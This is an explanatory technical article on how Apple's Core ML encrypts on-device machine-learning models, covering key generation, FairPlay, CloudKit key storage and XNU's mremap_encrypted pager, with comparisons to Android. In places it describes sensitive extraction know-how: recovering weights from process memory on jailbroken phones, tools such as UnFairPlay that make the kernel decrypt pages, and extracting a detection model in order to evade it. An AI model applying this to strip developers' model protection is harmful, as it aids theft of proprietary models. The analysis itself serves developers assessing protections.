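# Platform-provided encryption of on-device AI models: Apple's Core ML and its alternatives

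## Model files on a user's device and who can read them

With platform-provided model encryption, the maker of the operating system or device gives app developers a way to encrypt the machine-learning models in their apps, controls how the key reaches users' devices, and decrypts the model when the app loads it. Apple offers this through Core ML, the framework it introduced in 2017 for running machine-learning models inside apps. Apple presented the encryption in a 2020 developer talk, *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*. Samsung has a comparable feature in its Knox security platform, and some developers write their own encryption. How well any of these methods protects a model depends on who is trying to read it and how much of the phone that person controls.

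### What a model file contains

Apple defines a model as the result of applying a machine-learning algorithm to a set of training data. An app gives the model a new input, such as a photo, and gets back a prediction, such as the name of the object in the photo. In a neural network, the input passes through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies and adds the incoming numbers using weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights make up most of the file. In a session on Core ML 3, Apple told developers that a model "consists of mostly parameters" and gave the weights of the layers as the example.

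Apart from the weights, the contents of a model file are small but necessary. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI and defences against them, lists the network's structure, the operations it uses, its input and output formats, and extras such as labels or a vocabulary. Someone with both the structure and the weights has a working copy of the model, while someone with only the structure still needs the training data and computing time to make it useful.

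A developer starts with a Core ML model as either a single file (.mlmodel) or a newer package (.mlpackage) that stores the weights separately from the architecture. Xcode, Apple's programming environment, converts either one into a compiled model, a folder whose name ends in .mlmodelc. The app ships with this compiled model.

### Why the model is on the phone, and who else wants it

A company that keeps its model on a server can limit outsiders to sending inputs and seeing outputs. Developers give up that control for practical reasons. Huang and colleagues note that when the model is on the phone, the user's data stays there, the answer doesn't have to travel over the network, and the feature works offline. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) adds that running models on the device saves bandwidth, and that regulation in healthcare and finance often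 restricts sending sensitive data to outside servers.

The practice was already common by 2022. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. They had sought out apps likely to contain models, so that share overstates the general rate. Of the 2,312 top free apps in their sample, 190, or about 8 percent, contained models. Half of the apps with models had two or fewer, while 14 apps, all photo or video editors, had more than 20.

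The obvious motive for taking a model is to avoid paying for one. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, give the usual reasons companies treat weights as intellectual property: development is expensive, the result is a competitive advantage, and the techniques behind it may be proprietary. *Reverse Engineering Core ML*, an early post from Fritz AI, a company that made machine-learning tools for mobile developers, attributes most of the value to the training data. A competitor who copies the weights benefits from that data without having to collect it.

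Other attackers want to find inputs that the model misclassifies. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, extracted the model that an Android system service uses to detect sensitive images, and then used it to get around the detection. An attacker with a private copy can test as many altered images as they like without anyone else seeing the attempts.

### What compiling does and does not hide

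An unencrypted model file is easy to get at. An iPhone app comes as an IPA file, which the Library of Congress's *iOS App Store Package* describes as a ZIP archive with a set folder structure. One folder holds the program and the resources it depends on. Android packages are also archives. Apple encrypts the program code of App Store apps with FairPlay, its digital rights management system, but in Core ML's first years FairPlay did not encrypt the model folder stored next to the code.

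Developers quickly noticed that Core ML left model files readable. *Why Core ML will not work for your app (most likely)*, a 2017 developer's post, advised anyone with a proprietary model to avoid the new framework. Compiling a network built in Caffe, a popular toolkit at the time, produced text files that described the layers and binary files that held the weights, and anyone could find these files by opening the app with an archiving program.

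Fritz AI then took apart a compiled model from Core ML's early period and found the architecture in one file and the weights in another. Each layer's description included a number that pointed to a section of the weights file, where the weights were stored as ordinary decimal values. By matching the two, Fritz AI rebuilt a complete layer. The work was slow and manual, and building a general decompiler would have taken much more of it, but Fritz AI concluded that "simply compiling a Core ML model does not protect it against IP theft".

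The programmer imxieyi used the same weakness in *CoreML-MPS*, which read the weights directly from a compiled first-version model and ran them in a different Apple library. It came with a warning that Apple could change the undocumented format at any time.

Fritz AI's *Protecting Core ML Models*, written before Apple offered encryption, points out that other developers could steal a model without understanding its format by copying the whole compiled folder into their own app and loading it through Core ML's public interface. It suggests stopgaps such as disguising the folder's name, leaving some layers out of the file, downloading the model at launch, and encrypting the model with the developer's own code. It ends with the hope that Apple will provide something better.

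Apple has changed the format since these posts, but unencrypted models are no more secret than before. *Comparing ML Programs and Neural Networks*, in the documentation for Apple's coremltools conversion tools, says that the compiled folder of a newer model contains its program as text. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (January 2026) still judged it feasible, with some reverse engineering, to take an unencrypted model from one app and run it in another. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) converted 155 compiled models from Apple's own operating systems back into packages that standard tools can load.

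Hu and colleagues called Core ML models "gray-box", arguing that the framework does not share trained weights with third parties. This overstated the protection of unencrypted models, which were hard to read mostly because documentation was missing. The researchers also fooled ten Core ML models without needing the weights, with an average success rate of 75 percent, by using models from the Android versions of apps as stand-ins. Protecting a model on one platform is therefore less effective when a similar model ships unprotected on another.

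### Stored, moving and loaded data

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest, in transit, and in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group that promotes hardware protection for data during processing, defines these as data in storage, data crossing a network, and data that a processor is working on. An app's model is in transit when the user downloads the app, at rest in the phone's storage, and in use when the app loads it into memory to make a prediction.

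Encryption suits storage and transport because nobody has to read the data in the meantime. To run a model, however, a processor ordinarily needs the actual weights. Homomorphic encryption and other techniques allow calculation on encrypted numbers, but they require much more computation. Software therefore usually decrypts the weights before computing with them, and the EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that unauthorised people may get at data while a system processes it in clear text.

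An iPhone encrypts its storage. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the keys depend on a number fused into the individual chip, so the files become inaccessible if someone moves the storage to another device. This protects the owner's data from a thief, but it doesn't stop the owner from reading a developer's model, because the phone decrypts its own files for the software running on it.

When an app starts, the operating system gives it its own region of memory, called process memory, which other apps cannot read. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation by controlling which memory each app can access. The kernel itself can read all process memory. A plaintext model, meaning one that has been decrypted, is therefore hidden from other apps while it is in process memory, but anyone who has gained control of the kernel can read it.

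Secure hardware is designed to keep user data safe even when an attacker has compromised the main kernel. Apple's version, the Secure Enclave, is a separate processor on the same chip as the main one, with its own small operating system and a region of memory that looks encrypted to everything outside it. Software can request encryption or decryption with some of its keys but cannot extract those keys from the encryption circuit. Many Android phones use Arm's TrustZone technology to create a comparable isolated area.

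If isolated hardware decrypts a model and then passes it to an ordinary app, the key is protected but the weights are exposed in the app's process memory. Protecting the weights too requires running the computation in isolation. Apple does this for Face ID. On recent chips, the Neural Engine, the part of the processor that runs neural networks, switches into a secure mode with a separate encryption key and memory range while it converts images of the user's face into a mathematical representation. For app models, Huang and colleagues describe some designs that run the whole network in isolated hardware and others that isolate only selected layers or weights.

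### Three adversaries

The person with the least access has only the app file. They can unpack it on a computer and search it for models without running the app. Encryption at rest can stop this completely if the key is delivered separately from the app file. If an Android developer writes the key into the app's code, the app file contains both the encrypted model and its key.

A malicious app on an unmodified phone runs inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system places on every third-party app. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* says that the sandbox prevents these apps from accessing files stored by other apps, and that the system's programming interfaces don't let them raise their own privileges. So the malicious app cannot read another app's model, whether or not the developer encrypted it. Encryption at rest adds a second barrier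 in case a flaw exposes the files. If the flaw gives the malicious app control of the kernel, the app has the same access as an owner who has jailbroken the phone.

That owner is the difficult adversary, because jailbreaking an iPhone or rooting an Android phone removes the operating system's restrictions. The owner can then read every app's files, inspect any process, and attach an instrumentation tool, which is software that watches or changes what a running app does. Agyemang and colleagues distinguish an attacker with administrator rights on an otherwise standard device from one who also controls how the device starts up. The distinction matters for altering Apple's system files, but administrator rights are enough to read every model file.

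Although few users jailbreak their phones, an attacker doesn't need anyone else's phone to extract a model. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on a running model practical when attackers use their own instrumented devices, and much more demanding when the target is somebody else's phone. A competitor can buy a suitable phone and install the app like any customer. If all customers receive the same model, one successful extraction yields the model that everyone uses.

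Encryption at rest cannot by itself stop an attacker who controls the phone, because the app has to work on that phone too. Textbook cryptography assumes that the sender and recipient trust each other, and it protects their message from a third party. Here the recipient is the attacker, whose device must hold the key or at least be able to use it. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002), Chow, Eisen and colleagues described ordinary software encryption as "totally insecure where a hostile user may control the execution environment". Such a user can watch the cipher run and read the key from memory. Their countermeasure spread the key across large lookup tables so that it never appeared in one piece, and they aimed only for "a practical degree of protection".

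Even if the key is perfectly hidden, a device owner who can read process memory can get the decrypted model from there. App code has the same problem. A phone must decrypt a protected program in memory before running it, as Bureau Veritas' *iOS Apps on ARM Macs* explains, and security testers routinely collect the program at that point. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) describes an Android app that encrypted both its model and the code that decrypted it, but the decrypted model could still be extracted from memory.

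A platform vendor can do more to protect a model than an app developer can, because it controls the kernel, the key server and often the chip. Three things determine whether it uses that control to keep the model from the phone's owner: who holds the key; whether decryption happens in the app, in another part of the operating system or in secure hardware; and where the plaintext model is kept afterwards, in particular whether someone who controls the device can read it from ordinary process memory.

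## Core ML encryption: how the key is made, delivered and stored

Apple generates the key to an encrypted Core ML model, the developer encrypts the model with it, and every phone that runs the model has to fetch it. Apple has explained in some detail what happens before the app ships, but has said much less about what the phone does with the key. Outsiders know about that mostly from one reverse engineer's article and from error messages that developers have posted on Apple's forums.

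### Making the key and encrypting the model

A developer opens a model in Xcode and requests a key. According to Apple's 2020 talk, Xcode then contacts a server in Apple's cloud, which generates the key, stores it and sends back a copy. Xcode saves the copy as a model key file (.mlmodelkey) next to the model.

Each key belongs to a development team, the account under which a company builds its apps, and the developer must choose the same team for the key and the app. A mismatch may only show up when a phone requests the key. *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, quotes Core ML's error message for a missing key, which includes a reminder to check the team ID. A team can have many keys. *Fetching decryption key from server failed* (2023), another post on the forum, describes an app with a separate key for each model.

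To encrypt a model that ships inside the app, a developer only has to add the flag `--encrypt`, followed by the location of the key file, to the build settings. Apple's current documentation, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, still gives this instruction. At each build, Xcode compiles the model and then encrypts the result. The original model stays readable on the developer's computer, and only the encrypted compiled model goes into the app.

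All of this happens before the app reaches the App Store, so every phone needs the same key, and anyone who recovers it from one phone can decrypt the model in every copy of that version. Replacing a key is also slow because phones that already have the app hold a model encrypted with the old key. The developer in *ML models failed to decrypt and load* considered generating a new key but noted that this wouldn't help existing users until they updated the app.

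### Models delivered separately from the app

Apple announced encryption together with Core ML Model Deployment, a service that let developers update a model without updating the app. In Apple's demonstration, the developer packed the model into an archive (.mlarchive), uploaded it through a web dashboard and chose which devices should receive it. Phones downloaded the model in the background, at a time set by the operating system, and put the compiled model in the app's own storage area.

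Encrypting the model archive was optional, as an answer in the forum thread *Can I use both cloud deploy and encryption at same time?* confirms. If a key file was next to the model, Xcode preselected it and encrypted the archive's contents. In *MLModelCollection beginAccessing returns empty deployments*, a developer who downloaded an unencrypted archive from the dashboard found what looked like an ordinary zip file with weights inside.

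Apple has since deprecated the delivery service but kept the encryption. The release notes for the first iOS 16.4 beta, reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First Betas of iOS 16.4 and iPadOS 16.4 to Developers* (2023), recommended Background Assets and NSURLSession as replacements. Apple's *MLModelCollection*, the reference page for the class through which apps received these models, lists the class for iOS 14.0 to 17.4 only. The page gives no date for shutting down the servers. In January 2026 Pastuszak still described a download from Apple's servers as one of two ways to deliver a model, but new apps should not rely on it.

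NSURLSession is Apple's general interface for downloading data. Background Assets, which Apple described in a 2025 session, lets developers host an app's files on their own server, schedule the downloads and change the files without updating the app.

In *How to consume an mlarchive in app without MLModelCollection* (2023), a developer who planned to move model archives to cloud storage after the switch asked how an app could open them without the deprecated class. A compiled model avoids this problem because Core ML can load it from a location the app specifies. The developer can encrypt the compiled model, put it on any server and have the app download it. The server doesn't need the key, because the phone still gets it from Apple.

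### Fetching the key at first load

When an app loads an encrypted model for the first time, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it on the phone. The app's code only requests the model and waits. Neither the app file nor the developer's code contains the key, which avoids the weakness of Android apps that include both an encrypted model and its key.

The first load needs a network connection, so Apple introduced a loading method that lets the app keep working while it waits and handle any failure. If the app can't get the key, it receives a modelKeyFetch error, which Apple's sample code treats as a network problem.

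In the thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, one developer wanted phones to fetch the key during installation, when users are certain to be online. The accepted answer explains that the phone gets the key when the app loads the model, and suggests loading the model as soon as the user first opens the app.

After that, according to Apple, Core ML "won't ever need to fetch that key again", even if the user closes the app and reopens it offline. But *Fetching decryption key from server failed* describes an app that worked until an update, after which phones contacted the server for keys and failed to get them. Perhaps the update contained models with new keys, or perhaps the stored keys were lost in the update.

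Offline use also limits what Apple and the developer can do once a phone has the key. Apple described no expiry date for model keys and no way to withdraw one. Its FairPlay system for films and television does offer keys that expire. The 2016 *FairPlay Streaming Overview* explains that a company can send a rental key that stops working after a set time, or a short lease that the phone must renew while the film plays.

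### What Apple promised in 2020

Apple told developers that their models would be "encrypted at rest and in transit" and that the compiled model in the file system "remains encrypted at all times". It also said that "the decrypted model only exists in memory". Apple thus acknowledged that a decrypted copy exists while a model is in use, and promised only that this copy stays in memory.

The speakers didn't say whose memory holds that copy or whether the phone's owner can read it. They didn't mention jailbroken phones or secure hardware. They also didn't explain what Apple's server checks before it releases a key, or what "securely" means in their statement that the operating system "securely fetches and securely stores" the key. A developer could easily take "security" in the session's title to mean more protection than the speakers described.

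Apple emphasised convenience. Developers would get encryption "without having to set up your own hosting and key management", but they would have to trust Apple with a copy of every key.

### The encrypted file

Pastuszak, a consultant at the security company SecuRing, worked out the file format by reverse-engineering Apple's model compiler and inspecting a key file. The key file has two fields, KEY and IV, and Pastuszak concluded that Xcode encrypts models with AES-128. AES is the standard cipher for large amounts of data. AES-128 uses a 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible values, too many to try one by one. The IV, or initialisation vector, is a starting value that the cipher mixes into the data so that files with the same beginning can look different after encryption.

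An encrypted model is easy to recognise because its compiled folder contains an extra folder called "encryptioninfo" and its model files are unreadable apart from a short header. The files contain the letters LMNE, which Pastuszak thinks probably stand for "Encrypted Model" or something similar.

The header comes from 80 bytes of padding that Xcode adds to the start of the compiled model before encrypting the whole file. Xcode then replaces the first 80 bytes of the encrypted file with the original, readable padding. To decrypt the model, software has to encrypt the padding again and put the result back at the start of the file before decrypting the whole file.

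This detour has a plausible explanation, though Pastuszak doesn't give one. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the padding fills exactly five blocks and the model's own data begins in the sixth. If Xcode uses a common method called cipher block chaining, software needs the encrypted fifth block to decrypt the sixth correctly, and the encrypted fifth block is missing from the file. Apple uses cipher block chaining for FairPlay video, so it is a reasonable guess for models too. An attacker can't use the readable header to get around the encryption, because re-encrypting the header requires the key.

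### The key request

FairPlay delivers the key and decrypts the model. Pastuszak found that the phone's request to Apple contains the model's name, the developer's team ID and an identifier for the key. Someone who has the app can probably find all three, so the key's secrecy must depend on other parts of the exchange, such as how the server verifies that a phone is genuine and how it protects its reply.

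Apple has heavily obfuscated the code that builds the key request, deliberately making it hard to follow. Pastuszak wondered whether a changed request could make the server send the raw key, but could not get far enough into the code to try. The phone stores the signed key it receives and accesses it through what Pastuszak calls a "persistent key", a mechanism Apple has also obfuscated. Pastuszak never recovered the decryption key and instead controlled the model through the running app.

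One researcher failed to get through FairPlay's obfuscation, in an article about the whole path from model file to prediction. That is encouraging for Apple, but it is limited evidence, and a better-funded team might succeed. Apple can also change the code with any system update.

Pastuszak and Apple disagree about where the key comes from. According to Pastuszak, Xcode uploads it to Apple's server, whereas Apple said that the server generates it and sends Xcode a copy. Apple is the better authority because it runs the server. Its account also fits a forum post, *Xcode Cannot generate coreml model encryption key*, in which a developer using Xcode 14.2 reported that Xcode failed to create a key and asked the developer to sign in to iCloud. In both accounts, Apple and the developer have the key before any customer does.

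### Where Apple's server keeps the keys

Apple has not publicly described its key server, but error messages from failed requests contain clues. The most detailed message is from July 2025, when many apps temporarily could not get their keys. In *Reply to coreml Fetching decryption key from server failed* (2025), a developer posted a log in which the phone "could not create persistent key blob" because of an error from CloudKit, Apple's database service for storing app data in iCloud.

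CloudKit stores data as records grouped into zones. The log contains the message "Zone does not exist" and the missing zone's name, which consists of the word "Zone" and a ten-character string of letters and digits in the same format as Apple's team IDs. Apple most likely gives each development team its own zone and stores the team's model keys there as records. Another developer's error from the same month, in *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, contains the phrase "No records found", as one would expect if the server found the zone but not the key.

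Apple was already using CloudKit at least two years earlier. The log in *Fetching decryption key from server failed*, from May 2023, has the same wording about a persistent key blob, along with CloudKit error codes and a web status code for a temporarily unavailable service. Phones may have started reaching the database through an intermediate Apple service by 2025. The 2023 errors look like those that Apple's CloudKit software produces on a phone, while the 2025 log includes a source file path in a form typical of server programs.

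A developer cannot tell from any of this how well Apple guards the keys. The database may store them encrypted, with another Apple system controlling decryption. Even then, Apple must be able to supply a usable key to any new customer's phone at any time without the developer's involvement, so the developer cannot keep the key secret from Apple.

### Whether the Secure Enclave holds the key

Nothing in Apple's 2020 talk supports the common claim that the phone keeps the Core ML encryption key in the Secure Enclave. Whether the claim is right depends on how much people think the Secure Enclave does.

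An iPhone's storage encryption gives limited protection to every file on the phone, including a stored model key. It stops a thief from reading them, but not the owner of a jailbroken phone.

Apple could also have protected the model key itself with hardware. The phone could encrypt the stored key so that only its own Secure Enclave could unlock it, which would make a copy of the stored data useless on another phone. FairPlay does tie stored keys to a device for video. Apple's *FairPlay Streaming Overview* describes a "persistent play context" for offline viewing, which FairPlay links to one device and the app may save as a file. The "persistent key blob" in the developers' logs sounds like the equivalent for models ("blob" is programmers' slang for a lump of data that software stores without interpreting it).

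The same overview, however, does not mention the Secure Enclave and states that "the key handling and the content decryption occur on the kernel". If Core ML follows this design, the key is in the main system's memory whenever FairPlay uses it, however well the phone protects the stored copy. Apple wrote the overview for video in 2016, four years before it offered model encryption, and may have built the newer feature differently.

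The Secure Enclave's processor is poorly suited to decrypting hundreds of megabytes of model weights because Apple runs it at a low clock speed, partly to protect it against attacks that manipulate the clock or power supply. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that the Secure Enclave decrypts the model itself and never releases the key, although its dedicated AES engine makes this possible.

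Outsiders' findings about FairPlay also point to software on the main processor. *Analysis of Apple FairPlay DRM*, by the technology team at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, found that a kernel driver and a background program work together to decrypt apps' program code. Models may be decrypted differently, but a developer reported in *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error* that failures to decrypt them can persist after the app quits, until the user restarts the phone. This suggests that system software outside the app keeps track of decryption. The obfuscation that stopped Pastuszak is further evidence, because developers of copy protection use obfuscation to hide keys that pass through software an attacker can inspect. Apple would need it less if the key never left the Secure Enclave.

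*Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* (2025) adds a smaller piece of evidence from Macs. A developer could load an encrypted model on MacBooks with Apple's M2 and M4 chips. On a 2019 MacBook Air with an Intel processor, the model failed to load with the error "Operation not supported on this platform", although it loaded unencrypted. That Mac has Apple's T2 security chip, which includes a Secure Enclave, so having a Secure Enclave is evidently not enough for Core ML to decrypt a model. The test doesn't rule out a role for the Secure Enclave on newer Macs and iPhones, because Apple may never have written the necessary FairPlay software for Intel machines.

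FairPlay software probably handles the key while the phone decrypts the model, and the hardware may or may not give the stored copy of the key special protection. Apple hasn't said, and Pastuszak's analysis didn't cover the code that would settle it.

### The developer's copy

An attacker who gets the developer's key file can bypass all of these protections. The file contains the key in a form that Xcode can use directly, and anyone can download the app that contains the encrypted model. With both, the attacker can decrypt the model on an ordinary computer, without needing a jailbroken phone or having to deal with FairPlay.

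Apple advised developers to share the key file through their team's "secure key repository" so that colleagues can build the app too. However, Xcode saves the key file beside the model, and the build setting in Apple's sample code refers to a key file inside the project's source folder. A developer who uploads that whole folder to a code-hosting service also uploads the key.

The original, unencrypted model is usually kept with the key file, and an intruder who finds both doesn't need the key. An intruder on the computer that builds the app doesn't need it either, because that computer must have the unencrypted model to compile it. The key file adds a risk when it is sent or stored without the model, for instance in an email to a contractor or a backup of the team's passwords. A company that guards its model file closely may still be careless with the much smaller key file, even though anyone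 with the key can decrypt the published copy of the model.

Developers also sometimes turn encryption off for convenience. In *Reply to Local CoreML Model Encryption in Simulator* (2025), one developer encrypted only the release version of an app because the iPhone simulator, which runs apps on a Mac for testing, apparently cannot decrypt models. Every test version of such an app contains the unencrypted model, so the company has to keep those versions from leaking.

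If a key leaks, the developer can generate another and publish an update with a newly encrypted model. But anyone who saved a copy of the earlier app can still decrypt its model with the leaked key.

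## Core ML encryption: how the model is decrypted and where the plaintext goes

When an app loads an encrypted Core ML model, the kernel decrypts the files one page at a time, as software reads them, and puts the plaintext in ordinary memory. That memory almost certainly belongs to the app, so anyone who can read the app's process memory can read the weights.

The evidence comes from error messages that developers have posted and from the source code of XNU, Apple's kernel, most of which Apple publishes. The messages include the name of the kernel function that Core ML relies on, and the source code shows how that function works. The published source does not include FairPlay's decryption code.

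The details below come from XNU version 7195.101.1, which belongs to the iOS 14 generation, when Apple introduced model encryption. The relevant files have copyright dates up to 2020. Apple has published many versions since then, and the newest as of June 2026 was 12377.121.6, which includes *xnu kernel restricted*, a document about kernel defences. Cohen (2025) links the 12377 series to macOS 26 in *Roll xnu to 12377.1.9 (from macOS 26.0)*, a code change for a crash-reporting tool.

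Apple's next generation of operating systems was already near-final in September 2026, according to MacTrast's *Apple Seeds Release Candidates of iOS 27, iPadOS 27, macOS 27*. In *macOS 26 kernel open source?*, Quinn, an Apple support engineer, said Apple usually publishes the source code within a month of a release but had sometimes taken several months. Individual steps may therefore have changed since iOS 14. The general design seems to have lasted, because Pastuszak still found FairPlay decrypting models in January 2026.

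### From the app's request to a mapped file

Core ML has encrypted models decrypted through a system call, a program's request to the kernel. The call is evidently `mremap_encrypted`, which appears in Core ML's error messages when an encrypted model fails to load. In *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer quotes the message "failed to invoke mremap_encrypted with result = -1, error = 12". The same model loaded normally without encryption. Another developer reported almost the same message in *Bundle encrypted CoreML model within a third-party framework* (2021).

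The name `mremap_encrypted` refers to memory mapping, which lets a program access a file at a range of memory addresses without first copying the whole file into memory. The kernel fetches each page from storage when the program first uses it. `mremap_encrypted` changes an existing mapping so that the program gets decrypted pages at those addresses instead of the file's encrypted contents.

In Apple's source file *bsd/kern/kern_mman.c*, the call takes a range of addresses, an identifier for the kind of encryption, and the type of processor. It has no parameter for a key, so FairPlay must get the key some other way, most likely through a FairPlay decryption context that Core ML prepares before making the call.

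A load therefore goes roughly like this:

1. The app gives Core ML the location of the model.
2. Core ML has FairPlay set up a decryption context with the model's key, which the phone has stored or now fetches from Apple.
3. Core ML maps an encrypted file from the model into memory. The addresses still lead to unreadable data.
4. Core ML calls `mremap_encrypted` for those addresses.
5. The kernel works out which file is behind the addresses and requests a decrypter for it from FairPlay.
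6. The kernel replaces the mapping with one that supplies decrypted pages.

The published source covers the kernel's part and shows that Core ML must map the file first, because the call fails if no file backs the addresses. The FairPlay context is inferred from the fact that the call has no key parameter, and it is consistent with the "persistent key blob" in developers' error logs.

The source also helps explain the "error = 12" in the forum thread. On Apple's systems, error 12 normally means a failure to allocate memory, but `mremap_encrypted` also returns it when FairPlay fails to create a decrypter for any reason except a lack of permission, which has its own error number. So the developers' phones probably had enough memory but no working FairPlay context for the model.

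The developers' fixes support this reading. One team got the error on iOS 14.5 and 14.6 only when the model was inside a framework, a package of code and resources within the app. When they moved the model out of the framework, it loaded. Another developer left the model in a similar subfolder and fixed the problem by changing how the app looked up its location. The encrypted file was evidently fine, and the fault was probably in how Core ML or FairPlay matched the file to its key.

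If the kernel has no decrypter, the call returns a "not supported" error. That may explain the "Operation not supported on this platform" error on the Intel MacBook Air, although another part of Core ML could have produced that message.

### The decrypter that models share with apps

Apple's source has one identifier for encrypted models, `CRYPTID_MODEL_ENCRYPTION`, and another for the program code of apps, `CRYPTID_APP_ENCRYPTION`. Both select the same decrypter, "com.apple.unfree", which supports Pastuszak's finding that FairPlay decrypts models as well as program code. But the kernel also passes the identifier to the code that builds the new mapping, so Apple can treat models differently at that stage.

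Apple's *osfmk/kern/page_decrypt.h* defines what the kernel and the decrypter exchange. The kernel provides the file's path and the processor type, and gets back a function that decrypts one page, a function that cleans up afterwards, and private data that the kernel stores without interpreting. This data presumably contains the key or points to the FairPlay context that has it.

Apple's published kernel source contains only a hook for this decryption. The hook, in *osfmk/kern/page_decrypt.c*, is empty until another component sets it, and on an iPhone that component is FairPlay's kernel driver. Outsiders can therefore read the kernel's side of the exchange but have to reverse-engineer FairPlay's.

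Each time the kernel needs a page decrypted, it passes FairPlay the location of the encrypted data, the address where the result should go, and the data's offset in the file. FairPlay could in principle use the Secure Enclave for some of the work, but it would still have to write the plaintext to the address the kernel specified, in memory that the kernel can read.

Because FairPlay receives the position in the file, it can decrypt pages in any order. But the kernel passes it only 4,096 bytes at a time, without the encrypted block that precedes them. This complicates the guess that Xcode encrypts models with cipher block chaining, which needs that block for decryption. Xcode could solve this by starting a new chain every 4,096 bytes, with a starting value calculated from the position. Or FairPlay could read the missing block from the file itself, since a comment in the kernel source allows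 for a decrypter that reads files.

### What happens when software first reads a page

The kernel decrypts the model only after the call to `mremap_encrypted`, using a pager, which is the part of the kernel that fills memory pages with data when a program needs them. Apple calls this pager "apple protect". Its code has copyright dates from 2006 onwards, and according to the comments, it serves programs protected by DSMOS, short for "Don't Steal Mac OS X". Apple's programmers expected few encrypted programs, so they kept the pager's records in a simple list.

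When software first reads an address in the mapped file, the processor finds no page there and passes control to the kernel. The pager sets aside an empty page for the decrypted data and fetches the matching encrypted page from the file. If a code signature covers the encrypted page, the kernel checks the page against it before decryption.

FairPlay then decrypts the data into the empty page in steps of 4,096 bytes, four for each 16 KiB page. The pager copies any part of the file outside the encrypted range unchanged. The kernel then maps the new page at the address the software was trying to read, and the software continues. For the software, this is the same as reading any other mapped file, apart from a short delay. The Meituan Technology Team found the same 4,096-byte unit when it analysed FairPlay's driver for program code.

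If decryption fails at this point, the kernel waits ten milliseconds and lets the app retry the read, in case the decrypter has started working by then. The kernel does not report an error to the app, so an app that loses its FairPlay context after the mapping succeeds might freeze instead of showing one.

The kernel treats decrypted pages as unmodified copies of the file. When memory runs short, it can discard them and have FairPlay decrypt the data again later, so it doesn't need to save them to storage. The pager's function for saving changed pages only crashes the system, because Apple's programmers were sure that the kernel would never call it. If software changes a decrypted page, the kernel applies the change to a separate copy. This design supports Apple's 2020 statement that the decrypted model only exists in memory, at least for the pages that the pager supplies.

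### A 20 MiB weights file

Suppose a model has a 20 MiB weights file, which takes up 1,280 pages of 16 KiB each. Once `mremap_encrypted` has succeeded, the app has addresses for all 1,280 pages, but there is no plaintext in memory yet.

If Core ML reads the first tenth of the file, the kernel supplies 128 pages and calls FairPlay's decryption function 512 times. Memory then holds 2 MiB of plaintext weights, while the other 18 MiB exist only in encrypted form. A prediction normally uses every layer of the network, so by the end of the first prediction, software has usually read the whole file and FairPlay has decrypted all 1,280 pages in 5,120 calls. A text model may be an exception, because it can look up a few entries in a large vocabulary table and leave the rest unread.

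The amount of plaintext can also shrink. If the kernel discards 400 of the pages to free memory for something else, 880 remain, or 13.75 MiB. The next prediction reloads the discarded pages.

Decrypting pages as they are needed saves memory and makes loading faster, but it does little to stop an attacker. The kernel decrypts a page for any read through the app's mapping, so someone who controls the phone can read all the weights that way without waiting for the model to use them.

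### Whose memory holds the plaintext

`mremap_encrypted` changes the memory of whichever process calls it. Apps use Core ML as a library inside their own process, so if the library makes the call, the plaintext is in the app's memory. The forum errors suggest that the library does make the call, because developers received them as ordinary Core ML errors while their apps were loading models.

The errors don't prove that the app's own process loads the model. A separate system process could load it and pass the error message back to the app, and Apple may have moved this work since iOS 14. Attempts to extract models from running apps on jailbroken iPhones test this more directly. Which process loads the model makes little practical difference to the phone's owner, because someone who controls the kernel can also read a system process's memory.

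Apple has since strengthened the kernel. *xnu kernel restricted* describes the Secure Page Table Monitor, a highly privileged component that guards the tables that determine which memory each part of the system can reach. The monitor should make it harder for an attacker to take over a phone. It doesn't hide the weights from an attacker who has attached an instrumentation tool to the app, because the tool runs inside the app and can read whatever the app can.

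### The same mechanism for program code

App Store programs have used this mechanism for much longer than models have. Apple's *mach_loader.c*, the part of the kernel that prepares programs to run, calls the decrypter through the same interface. Experience with encrypted programs is therefore a good guide to what encryption can do for models.

Security testers have long collected iPhone program code after the phone decrypts it. Siguza's *UnFairPlay* describes a tool that recovered protected programs on Macs without the key. The tool used `mremap_encrypted` to make the kernel decrypt a program's pages, then saved the decrypted pages. According to the tool's description, the technique appears to have been used on iOS first.

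The Mac version worked even with System Integrity Protection enabled, a feature that limits what an administrator can do to the system. FairPlay's cipher and obfuscation didn't stop the tool, because it used Apple's own software to do the decryption. The tool only works on macOS 11.2.3 and earlier, so Apple presumably blocked this method in a later update, though not the separate method of reading a running program's memory.

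FairPlay gets the key differently for programs and models. The Meituan team found that an app's program code comes with a folder containing the encrypted key material and licence data for the individual user. A model's key comes from Apple's server, so Apple can refuse to send it to a new phone. This difference doesn't change where the plaintext goes after decryption.

According to a summary of the Meituan analysis, the team also extracted the AES keys for program code, despite FairPlay's obfuscation. Pastuszak did not manage to extract the keys for models. Since models and programs share a decrypter, the Meituan result makes it more likely that a skilled team could recover model keys too, though Apple may protect those keys differently.

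### How the weights reach the processor

The main processor can run program code directly from the decrypted pages, and it can use weights directly from them if the file stores the weights in a suitable format. However, an iPhone often runs neural networks on its graphics processor (GPU) or Neural Engine instead, and the weights must first reach that hardware.

The GPU and Neural Engine share main memory with the CPU, but each can access only the parts that the system allows. *xnu kernel restricted* explains that some kernel extensions can map memory for the coprocessors they control, using hardware that Apple calls DART. In principle, the GPU or Neural Engine could therefore read the decrypted pages in place, without a second copy.

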